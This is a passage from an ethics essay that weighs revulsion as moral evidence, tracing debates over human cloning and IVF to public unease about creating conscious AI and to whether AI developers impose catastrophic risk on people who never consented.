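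Kass supports the first premise by saying that horror is the fitting response to a violation and that widespread horror is evidence of one. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Smoke makes people cough, but most coughs have other causes. His examples have a similar weakness, because he chose acts that nearly everyone already condemns. They show that people feel revulsion at many real wrongs, but not how often they feel it at acts that aren't wrong.

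Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that cloning is wrong, and believes that people feel revulsion at 90% of serious wrongs. If they also feel it at 30% of innocent practices, learning that cloning repels people should raise her probability that it is wrong to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If they feel it at 80% of innocent practices, the figure is only 53%, and the revulsion has told her almost nothing.

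### Nussbaum and Midgley

In *Hiding from humanity*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) discusses Kass's essay as part of a wider attack on the use of disgust in law. She argues that revulsion at innocent things is common. People have felt sincere disgust at Jews, gay men, women's bodies and members of lower castes, though none of these people had done anything wrong. Anger usually involves a claim that someone has caused harm, which other people can check. Disgust, by contrast, she argues, involves "magical ideas of contamination" and an unrealistic wish for purity, so it should never be the basis for criminalizing an act.

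In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason, Nussbaum says Kass treats disgust as reliable evidence of wrongdoing. This slightly overstates his view, because he relies on disgust only in "crucial cases". But he does not explain how to recognise those cases without already knowing which acts are wrong.

In his essay, Kass lists the gay rights movement and the acceptance of births outside marriage among the changes that made the case against cloning harder to make. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that in May 2026, 62% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable and 58% said the same of having a baby outside marriage. Kass could reply that these majorities are mistaken, but people who agree with them have seen strong and widespread disapproval turn out to be unfounded within their own lifetimes.

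The British philosopher Mary Midgley took a position between the two. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argues that the "yuk factor" sometimes rests on legitimate objections, which people can eventually spell out, weigh, and endorse or dismiss. In her view, the feeling doesn't settle the question, but we shouldn't reject it at the outset as "mere feeling". Eckl, writing about farm animal breeding, builds on Midgley's idea that reasoning can be a function of well-ordered emotion rather than opposed to it.

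Midgley's approach is more useful than Kass's slogan because it gives opponents of a technology a task, which is to explain their repugnance. Kass himself, after defending unexplained repugnance, spends most of his essay explaining it.

### Kass's reasons for the revulsion

One of Kass's objections is about identity. A clone would have the genes of someone who had already lived, and people would always compare the two. He points out that defenders of cloning insist on the donor's consent while also saying that genes do not make a person who they are. If a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson, he asks, why should Gibson's permission matter? Defenders could answer that people may object to a stranger using their cells without believing that the clone would be them.

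The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, the panel that advised President Bill Clinton on cloning, considered the same worry in *Ethical Considerations*. Identical twins share their genes, yet they are plainly different people. The philosopher Hans Jonas had replied that ordinary twins start life together, whereas a clone would know how an earlier life with the same genes had turned out, and might feel that his future was already decided. The commission thought this was speculative, since a clone might not feel that way.

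Kass also fears that parents who chose a child's genes would try to control the child's life, which he calls despotism. Like his worry about identity and Sandel's worry about enhancement, this fear is partly a prediction that the experience of real families could prove wrong. The commission observed that parents already control much about their children, including when they are born and how they are schooled, although not their whole genome.

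His remaining objection is that cloning turns "begetting into making". He argues that parents who conceive a child in the usual way give life to an equal, while people who design a child stand above it as a craftsman stands above a chair. He considers this dehumanising "no matter how good the product". Here he agrees with Paul in giving an answer that doesn't depend on consequences, though he also calls cloning's likely results dangerous.

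### Telling a warning from unfamiliarity

Kass denies that cloning's strangeness or novelty is what repels people. He needs to show this because Waytz and Young found that people see a new medical procedure as more like playing God than an established one, even when the new one is described as safer.

Correcting people's factual mistakes about cloning is one way to find out what their revulsion is a response to. The commission described an instinctive fear of crowds of identical bodies with less distinct personalities, and called it scientifically inaccurate. A clone would begin as a baby and grow up in different circumstances from the original. If someone's revulsion disappears when she learns this, she was reacting to something that cloning would not produce.

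A friend of Kass's suggested another test. Suppose humans had always reproduced asexually, and someone invented sex as a way to have healthier and more varied children. The friend asked whether Kass would have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural. Kass replies that human life could never have existed without sexual reproduction, since desire for another person leads to love, society and much else. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether people who were used to asexual reproduction would be horrified by sex instead of cloning.

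*Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* (Jones and Carroll, 2001) describes a November 2001 poll in which 88% of Americans opposed cloning intended to produce a baby, but 54% supported cloning that would not produce one and might help to treat disease. Both begin with the same laboratory technique, and few people had any experience of either, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. People mostly objected to the creation of a cloned person.

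Revulsion is hard to judge by whether it lasts. If it fades with experience, it may have been only a reaction to novelty. Kass would say instead that people have become coarser, and he quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov on man's ability to get used to everything. But if lasting revulsion proves him right and fading revulsion shows only moral decline, no experience could count against his view. The testimony of adults conceived in a new way would carry more weight, because they have the most at stake. They can say whether they feel wronged, and a theory that ignored their answers would be hard to take seriously.

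Revulsion might also be a rule of thumb that usually works. Writing in Nautilus, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo applies an idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to the aversion to playing God. This aversion may discourage people from meddling with complicated systems they do not understand. That is sensible in everyday life, but it can mislead them when scientists do understand the system. If so, revulsion, like naturalness as a guide to safety, would count as evidence only until someone had examined the danger directly.

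### The safety case against cloning

Scientists had examined the danger of cloning and found it serious. A team led by Ian Wilmut at the Roslin Institute in Scotland replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult ewe's cell. The resulting lamb, Dolly, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The team described the work in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (1997). They had made 277 reconstructed eggs and transferred 29 embryos to ewes to get one live lamb. The National Academies put the success rate at 0.36% per reconstructed egg and 3.4% per embryo transferred.

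Most of those 276 failures were eggs that never developed far, not lambs that died. But the failures gave doctors no reason to think a human attempt would be safe. Within days of the announcement, President Clinton banned federal funding for attempts to clone people and gave the commission 90 days to report.

In *Recommendations of the Commission*, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission concluded that it was "at this time" morally unacceptable for anyone to try to create a child by cloning. The commissioners agreed on this because the technique was not safe. They asked Congress to ban such attempts, but wanted the law to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. They called for more discussion of the possible psychological harms and the effects on society's values, and left open whether cloning should one day be allowed.

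Like Kass, the commission placed a burden of proof on the people who wanted to experiment, but for a different reason. Doctors normally justify a risky treatment by the needs of a sick patient, but with cloning there is no patient until the experiment has begun. The law professor John Robertson replied that a cloned child would not otherwise exist, so the attempt would be for the child's benefit. The commission rejected this argument because it would excuse any amount of suffering if the child would otherwise never have been conceived.

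Robertson's point complicates even objections based on safety. If a disabled clone's life is still worth living, it is hard to say that cloning made the child worse off. The commission cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought there could still be a strong moral reason to have a different child without those burdens. People who judge acts by their overall results can easily accept that, but it is harder to explain why unsafe cloning would be wrong if every wrong must have a victim.

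Kass thought the commission had failed morally because, by his reading, it had not offered any agreed reason to object to cloning once it became safe. Ingrid and Paul would likewise disagree about whether a ban on AI should ever expire. In remarks printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), Clinton said the commission had unanimously found cloning unacceptably dangerous to the child and morally unacceptable to society. This sounds like two findings, but the commission considered cloning morally unacceptable because of the danger.

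In *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), the National Research Council still judged human cloning "dangerous and likely to fail". Many cloned animals died in the womb, some late in pregnancy, and newborn clones were often abnormal. The panel recommended a legal ban and a review of the science within five years. It thought Congress should reconsider the ban only if the procedure was likely to be safe and a broad national debate suggested that doing so was warranted. It took no view on whether safe cloning would be acceptable.

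In July 2002, the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired for President George W. Bush, published *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, a report more sympathetic to his view. Its argument went beyond safety. In CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the council's executive director stressed that the council's case against cloning babies did not depend on the changing state of the technology.

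Governments agreed about cloned babies more than their votes suggest. On 8 March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The non-binding declaration calls for a ban on all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, many of the countries that voted against it, including the United Kingdom, did so because it made no explicit exception for cloning embryos for research, so the 34 votes do not measure support for cloning people. The same dispute had stalled a binding treaty, and in November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the treaty debate, according to the United Nations' record of the talks.

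### Did opposition exceed the risk?

Gallup's *Cloning* tracks American opinion from 2001 to May 2026. The table gives selected years.

| Year | Cloning humans is morally acceptable | Cloning humans is morally wrong | Cloning animals is morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 88% | 31% |
| 2010 | 9% | 88% | 31% |
| 2018 | 16% | 81% | 40% |
| 2025 | 8% | 87% | 34% |
| 2026 | 9% | 86% | 27% |

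Americans' acceptance of human cloning peaked in 2018 and has since fallen almost to where it began. Few moral questions have divided them so unevenly for so long.

This does not show that the public overreacted, because expert panels also wanted a ban on human cloning. They expected dead and damaged babies. With GM food, by contrast, experts considered the approved products safe and much of the public did not. Someone who cared only about consequences and believed the experts on cloning would also have answered "morally wrong". Any overreaction should appear only when people are asked to suppose that cloning is safe.

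YouGov's *United Kingdom* (2005), a British survey, asked respondents to assume that cloning had proved safe for both the baby and the woman carrying it. Only 10% would then allow it by law, and another 20% would allow it just for infertile couples. Sixty percent still opposed it, but only half of them said it should never be allowed, while the other half would not allow it for the foreseeable future.

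In the Wellcome Trust's *United Kingdom* (1997), a poll that did not stipulate safety, 72% said that human cloning should never be allowed and that all research should stop. The drop to 30% in 2005 may not be due to the safety stipulation, because the polls were eight years apart and people in 2005 could choose a milder form of refusal. Some of those who chose this option, "not for the foreseeable future", may also have doubted that cloning could really be safe, just as many people doubt that GM food is harmless when researchers ask them to imagine that it is.

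People may also oppose cloning because they fear bad results other than physical harm to the baby or the mother. In a poll of Americans in February 2001, about a third of those who thought cloning was a bad idea gave religious beliefs as their reason. 22% said it interfered with individuality, another 22% feared questionable uses, and 14% said the technology was dangerous. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls* concludes that physical danger accounts for only a small part of the opposition. That seems right, but a person who fears that a dictator will clone himself, or that a clone will grow up miserable, is still thinking about consequences.

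Religious reasons don't fully explain the opposition either. Jones and Carroll report that more than 80% of both religious and non-religious Americans opposed human cloning. But most people for whom religion was not very important would allow animal cloning, compared with 22% of those for whom it was very important. Perhaps people share a reaction to human cloning and explain it in whatever terms they have, as Kass would expect. They could also have reached the same verdict from different premises, as the commission and the President's Council did.

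Opposition to cloning therefore went beyond medical risk, at least in Britain, where a majority would have kept the ban even if the procedure were safe. It is harder to say how much of that opposition was non-consequentialist. The 30% who answered "never" come closest to being categorical opponents, and they are a much smaller share than the nearly nine in ten Americans who call cloning wrong.

### In vitro fertilisation

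IVF once attracted many of the same complaints. The science writer Philip Ball (2015) recalls a New York Times article headed "The Frankenstein myth becomes reality", published three years after Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe reported fertilising a human egg in the laboratory. As late as 1987, when the British government set out plans to regulate embryo research, one newspaper ran the headline "Clamp on Frankenstein scientists". By 2019 more than 8 million people had been born through IVF, and Gallup reports that Americans now widely regard it as morally acceptable.

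The intuition against IVF may have been weak from the start. Headlines are a poor guide to how many readers felt revulsion, since editors choose them to attract attention. The people who denounced the first IVF birth may also have spoken for relatively few others. By contrast, polls found almost everyone against cloning within weeks of the news about Dolly.

Healthy births gave people two further reasons to change their minds about IVF. It had given children to couples who could not otherwise have them, and the feared deformities had not appeared. A consequentialist should respond to both reasons. Because both came from the same births, it is difficult to say which mattered more.

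Polls on editing the genes of embryos come closer to isolating the effect of the benefit. In a 2020 Dutch survey listed by the Center for Genetics and Society, which asked people to assume that embryo editing was safe and effective, 69% approved of using it to prevent a severe muscle disease and 14% disapproved. Only 9% approved of using it to increase intelligence, and 72% disapproved. The technique and the assumed safety were the same, so the purpose made the difference. Purpose has had less effect on opinions of cloning. In the American poll of February 2001, only 20% thought that helping infertile couples would justify it, and only 28% thought that saving lives with copied organs would.

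Familiarity probably helped IVF too, since many people now know a child conceived that way. Kass worried that films, cartoons and jokes were making the public more accepting of cloning in the same way, but the Gallup series suggests that they didn't. Cloned animals have existed since the 1990s, yet Americans' acceptance of animal cloning hit a record low in 2026. But people have heard about cloning for decades without living with it, since few have knowingly encountered a cloned animal and there are no cloned children. Chatbots are more like IVF, because people use them and can see what they do.

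Kass gave another reason why the acceptance of IVF did not show that its critics were wrong. They had warned that the principles used to defend IVF would later justify cloning. Defenders replied that society could tell the two apart, but Kass complains that some of them then cited IVF as a precedent for cloning. Robertson did make that argument, but the public has kept the distinction. Nearly fifty years after the first IVF birth, 9% of Americans accept human cloning.

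One objection to IVF, that it leads to the destruction of leftover frozen embryos, has also survived. Among Americans, 49% call destroying them morally acceptable and 43% call it wrong. Midgley's account fits this better than Kass's or Nussbaum's. Most people seem to have set aside the complaint that doctors were making monsters, but many still accept that an embryo has moral standing, a claim that opponents can state and defend.

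## Unease at building minds

Kass feared that cloning would turn a child into something manufactured. A conscious machine would be manufactured from the start, and its makers would probably want to sell it. People who find this troubling may be concerned for the machine, for human beings, or for neither.

Making a mind may wrong that mind, because it could suffer or be owned. Making human-like machines may also wrong people, by making what is distinctive about them less clear or less valued. And some people think humans have no right to make minds, regardless of who is affected.

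These objections apply to different cases. Suppose a company runs a conscious system that is in constant pain but has no face or voice. The company may be wronging it terribly, yet nobody will mistake it for a person. A chatbot that feels nothing but persuades lonely users that it loves them misleads those users, but the chatbot itself isn't wronged. Suppose instead that a scientist makes one contented mind, sets it free and never tells anyone. It doesn't suffer, nobody owns it and it confuses nobody. Anyone who still objects must think that making it was wrong in itself.

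### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

Concern for the machine can rest entirely on consequences. The philosopher Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks doing so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should risk adding to the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
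2. Conscious machines might add to it enormously and irreversibly.
3. Nobody can calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or of suffering.
4. It is wrong to run an incalculable risk of this size.
5. So people should not risk creating conscious machines until they understand much more.

Metzinger accepts that there may be no conscious machines for centuries, but he thinks they could eventually far outnumber human beings, so any suffering could be on a very large scale. He also thinks companies might have a commercial reason to build machines that suffer, because a machine that badly wants a state to end may learn faster.

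The ban is provisional. Better evidence could end it before 2050 or extend it beyond then. Metzinger also proposes four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences a bad state as its own.
- Some of its states are ones it wants to end.
- It cannot recognise those states as mere representations, so it cannot distance itself from them.

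Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. For example, a machine might register that its goals had failed but treat this as information about a system, without any sense that it was happening to "me". If engineers could be sure they had built such a machine, Metzinger's argument would give no reason to ban it. He calls deliberately creating artificial selves a red line, but only while so little is known. The AI researchers who imagined working on a model with subjective experience likewise objected mainly when the project had no safeguards.

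His argument depends largely on his view that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. If nine in ten conscious machines would lead happy lives, someone who agreed with him on the facts and cared just as much about the machines, but gave happiness and suffering equal weight, might want to build as many as possible.

The objection to owning an artificial mind is hard to explain only as a concern about suffering. Metzinger suggests that a machine might suffer from knowing that it was a mere research tool, or from its creators' disrespect, and in his argument these things matter because they cause suffering. But someone who thinks it wrong to make a being in order to own it would object even if ownership never bothered the being.

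Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, replies that Metzinger's argument is unsound and rests on a category error, the mistake of applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. He notes that, from an AI perspective, "consciousness" means a set of cognitive-like capacities that would arguably make systems better at human tasks. A machine could presumably have these capacities and feel nothing, and then it would be wrong to talk about its suffering.

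That would be a good answer only if Metzinger claimed that advanced AI is bound to suffer. He claims that it might, and he thinks its suffering could be very unlike ours. His ban also concerns felt experience, not cognitive skill. A critic therefore has to show that machines cannot feel, or that the chance that they can is too small to worry about.

The scope of the ban is a bigger difficulty. Without a good theory of consciousness, it is hard to say which research "knowingly risks" producing it. Depending on how broadly that phrase is read, the ban could stop almost nothing or most work on advanced AI. Metzinger also admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering could create the first case of it.

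### Machines that seem human

People can worry about blurring the line between humans and machines whether or not machines are conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared programs that imitate people to counterfeit money, which does harm because people take it for real money. His worry is about consequences, since people who cannot tell humans from machines may trust the wrong ones. But someone could also feel that a convincing imitation degrades humanity even if it fools nobody.

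Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish realistic threats, such as those to jobs and safety, from identity threats, to what makes a group distinctive. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) reviews research that applies this distinction to robots. Several studies suggest that robots built to look human can make people feel that human uniqueness is threatened. Robots that outperformed people on physical and mental tasks provoked a sense of realistic threat, as did more autonomous robots. In another study, people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were more negative about AI and less willing to credit it with emotions.

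That last result is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction, since people who dislike robots have a motive to insist that humans are special. The two threats are also hard to separate in practice, because a robot that does a person's job better than she does threatens both her income and her sense of what people are for.

Pauketat and Anthis then surveyed 300 Americans to find out what predicts moral consideration for AI, such as support for AI rights. They measured both kinds of threat, but neither was among the strongest predictors. One of the strongest was "substratism", or prejudice against AI because it is not made of biological material. People with this prejudice are bound to show AI less consideration, so the result is less informative than it sounds. The survey also covered how people think AI should be treated, not whether they think anyone should build it.

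Discomfort with machines that seem to feel is better documented. Psychologists have found that people credit machines with some ability to think and plan but almost none to feel. In 2012, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people can be unnerved by a machine that seems able to feel. They linked this to the "uncanny valley", the eeriness people report when a robot looks almost human. A machine would also have to feel in order to suffer, so the quality that makes people uneasy could give the machine a claim on their concern.

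### Machines making moral decisions

People also object to machines that seem to have too little mind. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read about a life-and-death decision or a parole decision and rated how permissible it was for a human or a machine to make it. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

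| Decision | Outcome | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a suspected terrorist | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |

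In the surgery cases, the doctor and the computer made the same decision with the same result, but participants thought it was less appropriate for the computer to make it. Their objection could still be consequentialist, because one good result is little evidence that the computer was a safe choice, just as getting home without an accident is little evidence that a drunk driver was safe.

Bigman and Gray told 201 people the success rates of a doctor and a computer and asked which should decide about a surgery. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. Most people therefore gave up their preference for a human when it would have meant 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 decisions, although 28% kept it.

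In another version of the study, each participant rated only the doctor or only the computer. Although all of them read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, a 95% success rate did not make either the doctor or the computer significantly more acceptable. People seem to give little weight to a machine's advantage unless they have to choose between it and a human, so surveys that ask about AI alone may make objections look more fixed than they are.

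Participants' belief that machines cannot fully think or feel statistically accounted for much of the aversion. If that belief is the reason, people should find a machine with feelings more acceptable. Bigman and Gray tested this by having 240 people listen to the computer, which either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it did. Listeners rated the expressive version slightly more acceptable (2.43 compared with 2.29), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the expressive version unnerved people, which cancelled out any benefit. But listeners rated its capacity for feeling at only 1.95 out of 5, so most hardly believed it had emotions.

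Most participants accepted some role for a computer. When 100 people could choose a doctor, a computer or a doctor advised by a computer, 64 chose the doctor with advice, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer. They mostly objected to a machine making the final decision, and their choices don't show what they would think about building a conscious one.

### What Americans say about sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed Americans since 2021 about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report the latest wave, from November and December 2024. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021.

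The question is about a global ban on developing sentience in AI. The percentages include people who agreed only "somewhat" and leave out those who had no opinion. The trend is less certain than it looks, because a press release from the Sentience Institute gives 69% for 2023. Support for a ban was only 57% when the researchers put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where many psychologists recruit participants. That sample was more liberal, more educated and more familiar with AI.

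In the 2023 *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. But 85% agreed that AI should be subservient to humans. Unless many respondents had no opinion on one of these questions, more than half must have agreed with both respect and subservience.

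The two answers are compatible. A person can treat a servant or a dog with respect, and some respondents may have pictured an ordinary machine when asked about subservience and a sentient one when asked about respect. But the answers are hard to reconcile with the view that making a mind to serve wrongs it. Most Americans seem to think that a sentient machine would deserve decent treatment from the people it served.

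The surveys did not ask people why they wanted a ban, so we have to infer their reasons from other answers. The institute counts support for a ban as a form of moral consideration, because a ban might protect sentient machines. But in the 2021 survey, people who were more cautious about AI development tended to care less about future sentient AI, the opposite of what we would expect if they supported a ban for that reason. Perceived threat from AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, while agreement that sentient AI deserves respect fell from 75% to 71%. These results suggest that many supporters of a ban want to protect people.

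Some of this unease may come from a wish to keep people and machines distinct. In 2021, 63% of survey respondents supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans, slightly more than the 58% who supported a ban on sentient AI. Enhancing a human blurs the line between people and machines but does not create a new mind that might suffer. This is only weak evidence, since respondents may also have worried that enhancement would be dangerous or give rich people an unfair advantage.

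Some support for a ban may not be very deep. In the 2024 survey, only 35% thought sentient AI was possible, while 40% were unsure and 25% thought it was impossible. Roughly three in ten respondents must therefore have supported a ban even though they were unsure that sentient AI was possible or thought it impossible. That is reasonable as a precaution, but a ban is also easy to support when it seems unlikely to require giving anything up. By contrast, 17% believed sentient AI already existed.

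Researchers could learn more by asking supporters of a ban about particular cases. People who care about the machine should object less to a mind that engineers had made incapable of suffering, and those who care about the boundary between humans and machines should object less to one that nobody could mistake for a human. Anyone whose objection weakened in neither case might think that humans should not make minds, or might simply be afraid of what the machine would do.

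### Shutting down a machine that claims to be conscious

Participants in a study by Eriksson and colleagues rated the acceptability of shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious at an average of 5.24 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is hard to reconcile with the view that unease at building minds is concern for the machine. If people thought that such a system might have a mind and that ending it would wrong that mind, they should have been much more reluctant.

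Concern for the boundary between humans and machines explains the rating more easily. Accepting a machine's claim to be conscious would give it a status that people may want to keep for humans and animals, and shutting it down denies the claim. The many Americans who expect AI to make it too hard to say what is human might even find the shutdown reassuring.

But the participants may not have believed the machine. A program can produce the sentence "I am conscious" without feeling anything, so someone who would never harm a conscious being could switch it off without hesitation. The rating therefore shows that claiming to be conscious gives a machine little protection, but it doesn't show how much protection actual consciousness would give.

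Someone who believed the machine was conscious might still accept the shutdown. Metzinger argues for preventing suffering, and a painless shutdown would end any suffering the machine had. People who oppose creating conscious machines for that reason need not think it wrong to switch one off. The rating more strongly suggests that few of these participants thought a conscious machine has a right to continue existing.

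An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that scientists had established the machine was conscious and enjoyed its existence. If the shutdown became much less acceptable, disbelief probably explained the original rating. If it stayed acceptable, and was most acceptable when the machine looked and talked like a person, concern for the boundary between humans and machines would be the better explanation.

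### Pope Leo XIV on rights for machines

In a speech on 30 October to a meeting organised by the Vatican's academy for bioethics, Pope Leo XIV rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He said that machines are tools, not persons, and quoted his encyclical's statement that AI systems have no experiences, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means.

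If the claim that machines cannot feel is only about current AI, Metzinger could accept it, since his argument is about what later systems might feel. If it is about every machine that people could ever build, there is no artificial suffering to prevent and nobody can wrong a machine by making it.

The Pope's stated reason for refusing rights to machines is that such rights could obscure human responsibility and leave those who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". This worry is about consequences and needs no religious premise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who heard the speech, endorsed all five of its main points in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026).

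Leo XIV said that people have a responsibility to guide AI, change it and, when necessary, reject its applications. He did not say that creating minds should be left to God. He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective human oversight. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants similarly wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice.

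His warning is a stronger argument against legal personhood than against rights. Companies already have legal personhood, and people harmed by one often struggle to find anyone who will take responsibility. Letting developers transfer liability to their own software would make this worse. But the law can protect a creature without holding it responsible for anything. It forbids cruelty to dogs, and when a dog bites someone, the victim can still sue the owner.

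## Risk imposed without consent

Suing a dog's owner works because the victim survives and the owner can pay. Neither would be true if advanced AI killed everyone, so anyone who objects to that danger has to object before the harm occurs. Some critics say that AI companies are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. As an argument, the objection runs as follows:

1. AI developers expose everyone to a chance of grave harm.
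2. Most of the people they expose have not agreed to this.
3. Exposing people to a grave risk without their agreement wrongs them, unless something justifies it.
4. Nothing justifies it in this case.
5. Therefore AI developers wrong the people they expose.

The objection has something in common with both Ingrid's and Paul's. Like Ingrid's, it depends on there being a real danger, but it does not rest only on expected results. Someone could think the gamble was good on balance and still say the companies had no right to make it for them.

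### The same risk with and without volunteers

Suppose two companies each test a new technology on 2,000 people, and everyone involved runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The first company recruits volunteers who understand the danger. The second runs its test beside a town of 2,000 people and asks nobody. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases:

2,000 × 0.001 = 2.

Many people would think the second company had done something worse, but anyone who counts only deaths has to disagree. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* criticizes utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce, for drawing no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose.

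The two tests differ in more than consent. People who volunteer presumably think the gain is worth the danger, while the townspeople may gain nothing and had no chance to take precautions. To isolate consent, we have to suppose that both groups benefit equally, that nobody in the town is frightened, and that the townspeople would have agreed if asked. If the second company still wrongs them, it is by making a decision that was theirs to make. The wrong now seems smaller, but it has not obviously disappeared, since a surgeon who operates without asking does something wrong even if the patient would have agreed.

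In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson describes a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would result in 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from releasing the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. If the repairman offered to go, much of the difficulty would disappear, although his chance of dying would be the same.

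### Whether developers impose the risk

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but the first premise requires only that the chance be too large to ignore. A company could accept this and still deny that it exposes anyone to the risk. It could argue that its competitors would carry on if it stopped, and that its presence may even make everyone safer if it is more careful than they are.

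Whether this defence works depends on what counts as imposing a risk. Hansson leaves open whether a person must make an outcome more probable or only contribute to it. On the first definition, a careful company might impose no risk even though the industry as a whole does, but every company can believe it is the careful one. If three people take turns firing at a stranger, none of them escapes blame because another would have taken his turn. The defence is better at redirecting the objection towards the governments that could stop all the companies at once.

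### Whether people have agreed

People can avoid the risk of a plane crash by not flying, but those who never use AI are as exposed to an AI catastrophe as any user. This weakens the argument, made in reply to the second premise, that people accept AI by using it, much as passengers who board a plane accept a small chance that it will crash. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 46% said they used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them little or not at all.

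David Hume made a similar argument about government in the eighteenth century, writing that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying there if he can leave only by jumping into the sea. A customer who uses a chatbot and likes it has also not approved whatever the company builds next.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people could not validly consent even if the companies asked them, because nobody can explain or predict what a superintelligent system would do, and so nobody would know what they were agreeing to. But people sometimes accept dangers they cannot describe. The first volunteers for a new drug agree to risk side effects that nobody has seen, and we usually think their consent counts if they know how little the doctors know. If Yampolskiy is right, no vote could authorise superintelligence until someone can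 predict what it will do, and the demand for consent amounts to a ban until then.

### Toast, driving and Russian roulette

The third premise seems obvious in extreme cases. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The gun does not fire, and the sleeper feels no fear. The player still seems to have violated the sleeper's rights, and a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop him. Philosophers call this a "pure" risk imposition, because no harm follows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, an engineer leaves a bridge unreinforced although it has a 50% chance of falling under a heavy load. The bridge holds, but few people would say that this made her decision right.

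Ordinary life also imposes risks, however. Smith points out that making toast carries a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If imposing any risk without permission wronged someone, people would wrong others by making toast or driving to work. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is that only risks above some threshold violate rights, and the other is that people may sometimes infringe a right if they compensate the person who holds it.

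The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who gave the problem its best-known form, thought a probability threshold was arbitrary. Under a theory in which stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, there is no minimum harm, so there is no obvious basis for a minimum probability.

Smith adds two counterexamples. In the first, the threshold is one in 500,000, and the roulette player picks his gun at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The risk is now below the threshold, but the player still seems to violate the sleeper's rights. In the second, a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, where a million people would each face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, dumping it in the river violates nobody's rights, although there is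 about a 63% chance that someone will be harmed.

Extinction differs from the river case because everyone would die together. If the chance of extinction is 2%, each person's chance of dying from it is at least 2%. Any risk threshold low enough to forbid dangerous driving would be far below that. People who think AI is that risky can therefore object to it without also objecting to everyday activities that carry tiny risks, such as making toast. The paralysis problem becomes serious for them only if the probability of extinction is tiny.

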